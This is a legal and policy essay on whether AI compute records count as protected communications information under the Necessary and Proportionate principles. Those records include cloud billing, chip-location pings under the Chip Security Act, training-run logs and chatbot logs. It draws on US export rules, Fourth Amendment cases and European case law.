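In November 2026, the United States gave data centres a new reason to examine their customers. Companies based in China already needed a licence to obtain advanced American AI chips, but American export rules did not prevent them from renting the same chips from data centres in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014.

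The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

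"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. American export rules calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying two numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation.

The score uses the chip's most favourable combination. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cores of AI chips can do both in one clock cycle. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from getting a higher score just because it uses less precise numbers.

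An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the result is the same. This agrees with the TPP of 15,840 that *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news article, gives for the later H200, since IFP notes that the two chips have equal processing performance. If the aggregate is simply the sum of the chips' scores, the threshold is

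12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

The company that rented 2,000 H100s would be at more than two and a half times the threshold, and the nurse at about 0.1% of it. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold.

Unlike FLOP, which measures how much work chips have done, TPP measures how fast they can work. A provider can therefore check the threshold without knowing how long the customer's jobs ran or how busy the chips were. It needs the type and number of chips the customer can use, which are among the least personal fields in its records.

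A provider also needs to know who the customer is. BIS expects data centres to perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot safely ignore warning signs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the threshold applies across data centres linked to work as one, and that a licence can become necessary if a centre's use changes after the chips arrive. Providers will therefore have to keep their information up to date and may need to combine it across sites.

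The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is using the chips for, which could reveal much more than a count of chips.

A separate reporting arrangement covers five countries where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exports there now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports.

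Most of the information the rule calls for concerns companies, and few individuals could afford 760 H100s. However, providers may have to look at small accounts too, because a company could divide its use among many of them to stay below the threshold. Checking who owns a company can also identify individuals, such as the founder of a shell company. The principles' separate limits on compulsory identification determine whether a state may require providers to verify their customers this way.

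### Individuals, small groups and large companies

An individual's records, taken as a whole, probably count as protected information. The login times, internet addresses and project labels come directly from what the person sent the provider, and the name and payment details link it all to a person. The number of chip-hours is a weaker case on its own, but the definition covers information that "includes" a person's communications as well as information about those communications. A government that obtained the complete records would therefore obtain protected information even if some fields did not qualify separately. The only good ground for disagreeing is that communications are limited to exchanges between people, and *Copland* and the drafters' own examples both count against that reading.

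An individual in the EU may not need their billing records to count as "protected information" under the principles, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data whether or not it concerns a communication. A bill in someone's name therefore has some legal protection there.

Small groups should usually get the same answer. Suppose four journalists rent chips to train a model that sorts leaked documents. The account is in their newspaper's name, but the activity log shows which of them logged in and when, and a label might identify the leak. Even a jump in the total the week after a source handed over the files could be revealing. The European Court has protected the communications of non-governmental organisations, and *Copland* suggests account ownership does not matter much.

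Whether a large company's records are protected depends on the data field. Its total chip-hours, chip types and payments are probably not protected, because they reveal almost nothing about any person, and the drafters probably did not mean "a person" to include a corporation. If they did, the broad reading of communications would protect even these totals. European case law offers limited support for including corporations. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials had ordered companies to hand over a copy of everything on a shared server. The European Court found that this interfered with the companies' own rights, but it allowed Norway more latitude because they were not individuals, and upheld the order.

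The company's records of individual logins are different because they concern its employees' communications. A regulator could avoid most of the difficulty by asking for monthly totals and leaving names, addresses and login times with the provider.

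## Does the location of an AI chip count?

Governments that enforce export controls want to know where each advanced chip is, regardless of who is using it. Location is one of the few kinds of data that the principles mention by name. Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text gives "location-tracking information including IP addresses" and "identifiers of communication equipment used in communications" as examples of communications. A chip-location record does look less personal than a bill, because it may contain no customer's name, payment or session times.

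The most familiar identifier of this kind is the serial number a mobile phone sends when it connects to a network. AI chips have an equivalent. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically.

An AI chip is less clearly "communication equipment". In a data centre, network cards, cables and switches carry the customers' data, and the chip does arithmetic on it after it arrives. But when someone asks a chatbot a question, the chip computes the reply, so it plays a part in the exchange. If that is enough to make it communication equipment, the phrase also covers the memory and disks in the same machine, which is probably more than the drafters intended.

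Linking the chip to a person is a bigger problem. A phone usually stays with one owner for years, but a chip in a cloud data centre may run a student's job in the morning and a bank's in the afternoon, and neither customer knows its serial number. To connect the chip to a customer, someone would have to match that number with the provider's logs.

The location of a chip matters under the principles only if it reveals something about where a person is or what that person does. The drafters worried that a state could map someone's movements over time, or identify everyone at a place such as a demonstration. When EFF applied the principles to American law, it likewise referred to information that "allows for the monitoring of a person's location".

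### How a location check works

Satellite positioning does not work well for this purpose. According to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. A popular alternative is to time how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
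2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so

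maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. Signals travel faster through air than through fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even with a perfect radio link, a chip that replies that quickly could be at most 1,500 km away.

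The check gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Each millisecond of delay from congestion, an indirect cable route or the signing itself adds 100 km to the radius. A chip in the next street could therefore appear to be 1,000 km away, and a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved it. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. However, a smuggler who copied the secret key could answer from anywhere, so the method depends on the key staying secret.

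Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. It gives no measured error, so the demonstration is evidence that existing chips can be located this way, but it doesn't show how precisely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. More landmarks would make the results more precise, because the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

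A single check can produce a record with the chip's identifier, the landmark, the time, the delay and the internet address the reply came from. The delay is probably the least revealing of these, because it shows only that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. An internet address can lead to a single building or subscriber.

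The check is an electronic exchange, so on the broad reading of "communications", its result arises from a communication. But two machines carry out this exchange automatically, and nobody using the chip has sent or received anything. For an ordinary chip in a data centre, it is hard to call this "a person's communications" unless the company that owns the chip counts as a person.

### The Chip Security Act

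Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the same think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he later told senators, on 3 December, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

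The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would make exported chips easier to trace. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, as the committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, quotes the version the committee passed. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

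Commerce would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals, or "pings". The records they leave would probably differ as follows:

| Mechanism | How officials would learn the location | Likely contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone visits the approved site and counts the chips | Serial numbers, street address, date |
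| Attestation | The company declares where its chips are | Serial numbers, street address, name of the person who signs |
| Ping | The chip answers a timed signal | Chip identifier, time, delay, internet address |

Because the principles define protected information by its connection to communications, a record that reveals less about a chip's location can come closer to meeting the definition than one that reveals more. An inspector who counts chips and writes down the street address has not collected anything from an electronic communication, so the inspection record falls outside the definition even on the broad reading. A ping comes closer to meeting it, though it may show only that the chip is within 1,000 km of Kuala Lumpur.

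Under the bill, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations, including when there is evidence of tampering. The bill would not automatically give the government the results of successful checks, and the provisions that Rehman quotes do not settle who would keep them. Rehman also describes a section that would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end-user of every exported advanced chip. This is the part of the bill most likely to involve protected information, because it would link each location to a named end-user.

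Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify compliance with an international treaty on AI. That may be a good reason to keep it, but it also shows that a register built to catch smugglers could gain other uses. The principles call for assessing a record's potential uses, so a government could not consider only how the register helps catch smugglers.

The chip industry has opposed the bill on practical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*,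 reports that he remembers their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. The demonstration on H100s makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show that a worldwide system would work reliably. Congress has partly accommodated the industry by extending the bill's main deadline from 180 days to a year.

The Chip Security Act's future depends on the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that the Senate was set to include the Act in its version. In mid-November the Act was one of three chip bills still under consideration, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The outcome still seemed open at the start of December. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Democratic leader in the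 House was calling for the defence bill to include restrictions on technology reaching China.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over hidden tracking

Nvidia has begun introducing location checks without waiting for Congress. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarises a Reuters report, describes optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* adds that the software monitors power use and temperature, and that customers had to opt in.

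IANS reports that Nvidia will soon require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which seems to be the same software or a successor. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that BIS can audit them.

The principles place duties on states, so Nvidia's demand on its customers does not breach them by itself. An audit by BIS is different because a government agency would obtain the information. An auditor who also received the power readings might learn more than an address, as with the smart meters in *Naperville*.

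China has accused Nvidia of a more secretive kind of tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and to claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer notes that timing a chip's replies requires neither, and that the Chip Security Act does not call for them.

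The fear of hidden tracking had some basis, however. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Officials hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers. These trackers follow the shipment and do not depend on any feature of the chip.

The definition of protected information does not depend on whether tracking is open or secret. That distinction matters for other principles, such as those on legality and user notification. A separate principle limits the monitoring tools a state may force companies to build in.

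### Tracking things and tracking people

American courts have dealt with trackers hidden in goods since the 1980s. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police put a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a beeper in a can of ether. The Court held that using it to learn that the can was inside a private house was a search. It did not object to their using the beeper to trace the can to a storage warehouse, because the signal did not reveal which locker the can was in.

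*Karo* is probably the closest American case to a chip-location check. It suggests that tracking an object can invade someone's privacy, depending on how precise the tracking is and what sort of place the object is in. A check that shows only that a chip is somewhere in Malaysia is like tracking the object to the warehouse in *Karo*, while a check that places the chip in someone's spare bedroom is like tracking it to the house.

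The Necessary and Proportionate principles rely on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the decision in *Maynard*. Police had attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's car and tracked it for 28 days. The majority held that this was a search because the police had physically attached the device to his property. The principles cite two separate opinions that went further. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, accepted short-term monitoring on public streets but thought that longer monitoring infringed on privacy in most investigations. Justice Sotomayor agreed with him on that point.

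In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had used. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, even though the phone companies had created them for their own purposes. It also rejected the argument that the data were too imprecise. The records placed the phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. A location check that places a chip within a circle of 1,000 km radius covers an area about 300,000 times larger than the largest area in *Carpenter*.

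The Court extended this protection to much shorter records on 29 June 2026. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones were near the scene, a request known as a geofence warrant. *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that the appeals court had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data that Chatrie voluntarily exposed to Google. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the police had carried out a search. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

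*Chatrie* brings American law closer to the principles, whose drafters had worried about requests for data on everyone in a given place. It also weakens the argument that people lose their privacy by agreeing to share location data with a company. A chip owner who installs Nvidia's software might therefore have a better privacy claim than before, but the claim would still have to concern the owner's privacy. In *Carpenter* the Court called the phone almost a "feature of human anatomy" because it goes nearly everywhere its owner does, which a chip in a data centre rack does not.

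European case law gives the Necessary and Proportionate principles less support. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police had tracked a suspect in a series of bombings for about three months through a GPS device in an accomplice's car. The European Court of Human Rights found an interference with his private life, but it considered GPS tracking less intrusive than watching or listening to someone. It declined to apply the strict standards it had developed for phone tapping, and found no violation. The principles include location tracking in their definition of communications, and so reject the Court's distinction.

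None of these cases protects the location of an object for its own sake. Under their reasoning, long-term monitoring also matters less for a chip than for a phone. A landmark that checks a data-centre chip every hour for a year will produce 8,760 results, nearly all of them the same.

### A data centre, an office and a home

Information that the public can easily obtain falls outside the definition. Companies often announce their largest data centres, which are also hard to hide. The public can therefore often learn the address of such a site and that it contains AI chips, but usually not its inventory. Someone can know that a building contains tens of thousands of chips without knowing whether a chip with a particular serial number is among them. Some providers also publish only a data centre's region, so the public-availability test does not settle every case.

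Even a secret data-centre inventory is probably not protected information, because it isn't about anyone's communications. A data centre's customers may be in other countries, and its staff would work there whichever chips it held. This could change if the state combined the inventory with the provider's records of which customer used which chip, because the location would then become part of a customer's usage history. Even then, it would add little to the region already shown on the bill.

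A small firm's office is harder to classify. Suppose five engineers keep a server with eight AI chips in a back room. Their address is probably on their website, so a location check would reveal only that the firm owns the chips and has not moved them, which is mostly business information. Now suppose the office belongs to a group of exiled journalists who keep their address secret from the government they fled. A record of the server's location would also show where they work, and the internet address in a ping could connect the server to their other online activity. There is a strong case for protecting that record.

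The case is even stronger for a chip at home. Suppose the nurse who rented an H100 in the evenings instead buys an AI chip and installs it in her home computer. A landmark contacts the chip every hour, but the chip responds only when the computer is on. After a few months, someone reading the record might be able to infer when she is usually at home and when she went on holiday. If she moved, the responses would start coming from a new internet address. Some of these inferences would be unreliable, since she might leave the computer running while she was out. The record would still resemble the smart-meter readings in *Naperville*, and it would also include an internet address.

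On the narrow reading of communications, an automatic reply from her computer would not count, because she didn't exchange anything with anyone. But the principles list internet addresses as location-tracking information, and the address in this record would point to her household. It seems reasonable to treat the complete record as protected, even if a bare result of "not in China" would not be.

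Location checks could reach private homes. Since 2023, American export controls have restricted sales to China of the RTX 4090, a graphics card used in gaming computers. If a location rule covered cards like this, many of the owners outside the United States would be private individuals. Officials would have some reason to want these owners' records, because smugglers also move chips in small quantities. But officials could learn much more about large-scale smuggling by checking data centres, which would not require the names or home internet addresses of people who own a single card.

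## Do the logs of a training run count?

A regulator would learn far more about an AI system from a training-run log, which records what a chip did, than from a check of the chip's location. But most of the log's entries describe machines, so it isn't necessarily more personal.

To train a language model, software takes a batch of text and has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The software scores the errors, adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce them, and moves on to the next batch. A large run can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers call the average error the loss, and they watch it because a sudden jump can mean something has broken. Other programs monitor the chips, save copies of the model, and record who started which job.

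| Type of record | What it contains | Usual holder when the developer rents its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and loss | Size of the model, speed of learning, error at each step | Developer |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights, for restarting after a crash | Developer, often on the provider's disks |
| Hardware counters | How busy each chip is, its power use, network traffic | Provider, though the developer can usually see some |
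| Job-scheduler entries | Who submitted each job, when, and for how many chips | Developer, or the provider if it runs the scheduler |
| Training-data records | Lists of files and their sources, and the data itself | Developer, often on the provider's disks |

A developer that owns its data centre holds all of these. The large cloud companies monitor how customers use their hardware, for performance, resource management and security. But in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) found no public sign that these companies look into the details of the models their customers train.

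### Records of machines

A hardware counter reading that shows chip 212 drew 690 watts at 3:14 a.m. isn't public, so it meets the availability test, but it doesn't clearly meet the others. The chips in a training run constantly send each other partial results, and these exchanges would count as "communications" on the broad reading, which covers interactions that travel electronically. But it is hard to see whose communications they would be, since no person sends or receives them.

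The best argument for protecting the counter is that, like the student's chip-hours, it "arises from" the command that started the job. But on that reading, the phrase would also cover the data centre's cooling bill. The functional approach gives little support for protection either, because the type of program running is a fact about the job, and the person's working hours already appear in the login records.

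The loss has an even weaker link to anyone's communications. A bill records a customer's dealings with a provider, and a location check can record an internet address, but a loss value records only how well a model predicted some text. This makes training-run logs the hardest compute usage records to fit under the definition. Most settings are similar, with the small exception of run names and comments in settings files, which are words that engineers wrote, like the project label on the student's bill.

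Whether a checkpoint contains protected information depends mainly on what the developer trained it on. A checkpoint is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a message by opening it, but models sometimes memorise their training text. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including names, phone numbers and chat-room conversations. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so most of those passages would probably fail the availability test. A model trained on private emails could retain some of them in the same way, and a state that obtained a checkpoint could try to extract them.

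### Staff activity and training data

Job-scheduler entries fit the definition easily. An entry might show that a named engineer submitted a job for 512 chips at 2:40 on a Sunday morning. The entry arises from an instruction she sent electronically, and the public can't see it. The European Court's decision in *Copland* suggests that her employer's ownership of the system does not remove her privacy interest.

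If someone leaks a safety report, the logs of who opened the relevant files the night before may identify the source. The May 2014 text of Necessary and Proportionate calls surveillance a "serious infringement" of privacy when it is likely to reveal protected information that may put a person at risk of investigation. A regulator that only wants to know how a run went can ask the developer to replace names with numbers, but after an accident, investigators may need to know who overrode a warning.

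Protection varies more for records of training data. A list stating that a dataset contains two billion tokens of customer-service email describes many people's communications in aggregate and reveals nothing about any individual. The emails themselves are plainly protected. Public posts are generally unprotected, but a state that systematically gathered one person's posts from a dataset might trigger the clause on pervasive monitoring. Several AI companies train on their users' conversations unless the users opt out, so a training set may contain private messages to a chatbot.

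The size of a training run does not affect whether its dataset is protected. If the nurse from the earlier example trained a small model on ten years of text messages with her sister, the dataset would be fully protected, even though a regulator would have no interest in it.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, produces records that look much more personal than they are. They can include millions of transcripts in which the model writes code or answers questions. No person takes part in these exchanges if another program set the questions, but if the questions came from real users, the log contains those users' words.

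### Logs of people using a finished model

Once a model is in service, the company running it can log each user's prompts, the replies, the times and the number of tokens. These logs are the clearest case of protected information among AI computing records. A user sends words to a remote service and receives an answer, which counts as "communications" on all but the narrowest reading. The drafters' footnote already lists searches, and people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine. Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis opens with the question of what remains of free expression when reading a controversial document leaves a record for the state to examine. A log of a person's questions about that document would reveal more than a record that they had read it.

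Token counts and times deserve protection too, because the Necessary and Proportionate principles call for metadata to be treated like content. A count of 30,000 tokens at midnight might mean that someone pasted in a contract or a diary. A single entry reveals little, but a year of them would show when a person sleeps and works.

The best-known dispute over these logs arose from the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users believed they had erased, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September. Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld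 the order in January 2026. Both judges took users' privacy seriously but did not find it decisive. Stein distinguished an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, partly because ChatGPT users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI.

The principles define surveillance to include preserving and retaining information, and a court is part of the state. But the logs went to private litigants, and the drafters wrote their strict test for policing, national security and intelligence. The case is stronger evidence that these logs are sensitive than that the principles were breached. It also shows that removing names is not enough to make the logs anonymous, since people often identify themselves in what they write.

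### What a loss curve reveals

Far more people care about the losses of a company's models than about the temperatures of its chips. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have finished the first and largest stage of training but not reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use base-model loss to set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

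The loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text:

loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N,

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 4. The model would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

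OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

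Outsiders quickly drew conclusions about OpenAI from the figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, noted that the loss had changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, combined the figures with public remarks by OpenAI's president. It proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up the earlier stage for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied its accumulated research all at once. The writer offers this as the leading explanation, not as an established fact.

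Some of these inferences may be wrong. The blog post reports a concern that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, which its author doubts, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small. The figures also leave out reinforcement learning, a point that *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stressed when Anthropic published its own curve in reply. But even correct inferences would reveal only the company's pace and perhaps its past mistakes. OpenAI's engineers wrote the code in the test sample, so one could claim that the loss "arises from" their work, but nobody could recover a line of that code from the average loss.

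These published figures are available to the public, so they would not be protected now even if they had been before. OpenAI released only one result per model, so the logs behind the figures are still not public. Publishing the figures harms no individual, but a company that released logs containing its engineers' names might harm those engineers, because under the definition information loses protection once it is publicly available, no matter who released it.

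### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reasons to keep their logs secret, but those reasons are mostly commercial. For example, Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and did not mention privacy.

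A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. The principles do not protect trade secrets as such. A company with a trade secret mainly fears its competitors, so it may accept giving a loss curve to a regulator that must keep it confidential. For protected information, the drafters feared access by the state itself, and a promise of confidentiality does not remove that harm.

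The answer matters because the principles are demanding. If every confidential log were protected information, a safety regulator would need to show a judge that there was a serious crime or specific threat before learning how large a training run was. Companies could then use a human rights standard to avoid ordinary regulation. But private messages in a dataset remain protected even if a company calls the dataset a trade secret, and the people who wrote them may not know that the company has them.

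### Encryption and the American constitution

Lu's note is the most detailed legal study of how far the US government could go in monitoring compute. It treats basic usage data and the customer's own data very differently.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so the first question is whether a cloud provider is acting for the state when it examines its customers' work. Courts use several tests to decide this. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), an appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons to look for child abuse images, and so did not treat the company as a government agent. A cloud provider has similar reasons to count chip-hours. Lu argues that courts might well find that a provider was searching on the government's behalf if a law made it inspect training data it had never looked at before.

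If software flags a suspicious run and no employee checks it, an official who then opens the customer's files may learn more than the provider knew, and would arguably need a warrant. Appeals courts have disagreed on this point in cases about abuse images.

Lu considers what a customer can reasonably expect to stay private. Usage logs and quantities of compute probably get no constitutional protection under *Smith v. Maryland*, but encrypted content probably is protected. Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can hold their own encryption keys, so the provider cannot read the data it stores. They can also use confidential computing, which isolates data in secure hardware while the chips work on it. Lu compares these steps to locking a briefcase, and argues that a customer who takes them has not really handed the contents to the provider.

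The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which has never created a right to privacy. Defenders of encryption reply that a good key, unlike a foreign language, cannot be learned or guessed. Lu describes what customers expect more accurately than Kerr does, but acknowledges that courts have not settled the question for cloud data. One court thought encryption supported an expectation of privacy in a laptop, but still upheld the search on other grounds.

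The First Amendment gives providers a separate argument, because it limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow compulsory disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks that a report of a run's time and size would qualify, but that a duty to judge whether a model could help hackers might not, because it calls for an opinion. A law that made providers write decryption tools would be the most vulnerable to challenge, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech. This argument is the least certain. Apple raised it in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the court ruled.

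Encryption has no such role in the principles. A private message in a training set is protected whether or not the developer encrypted the file. Lu also distinguishes content from other data, a distinction the drafters rejected. The two approaches still give the same result for most training-run logs. Chip counters are unprotected under American law because the provider already has them, and under the principles because they are nobody's communications. The approaches differ on the scheduler entry that names the engineer. An American court would probably treat it as a business record, though *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided after Lu wrote, makes that less certain.

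### What developers already have to report

The European Union requires the most disclosure. Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must list the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, along with the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the type and origin of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of it becoming clear that the model will. These rules don't require step-by-step logs or staff names, and the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential.

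American states require developers to report less about compute. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer therefore has to know its total to tell whether the law covers it, but does not have to file the figure routinely. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains why and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

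California may soon seek more access to AI companies. Moses reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on embedding auditors in these companies, among other measures. An auditor working inside a company could come across scheduler entries and users' chats that a compute report would not include.

A report about a training run can include personal information. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. As Lu describes it, the report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. These details would be protected information whenever they concerned an individual. The draft also defined a training run as a person's "transaction" with a provider,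 and the principles use the same word in their definition of communications. The word's appearance in both does not make the chips' computation a communication.

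## What would a state have to show before obtaining protected compute records?

To obtain protected details such as a customer's phone number and internet address, a state would need a suitable law and purpose and would have to prove its case to a judge.

### The law and its purpose

A law that let a regulator demand anything "relevant to AI safety" would probably be too vague to satisfy the legality principle. Access Now's *US endorses principles it is not living up to* (2014) recounts how American officials once read a law about records "relevant to an authorized investigation" as covering all phone records passing through the United States. An agency's own rule would need a clear statute behind it. The principle also calls for periodic review with public participation. The comment period on the American remote-access rule, open until 19 January 2027 according to Morrison Foerster, would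 partly provide that.

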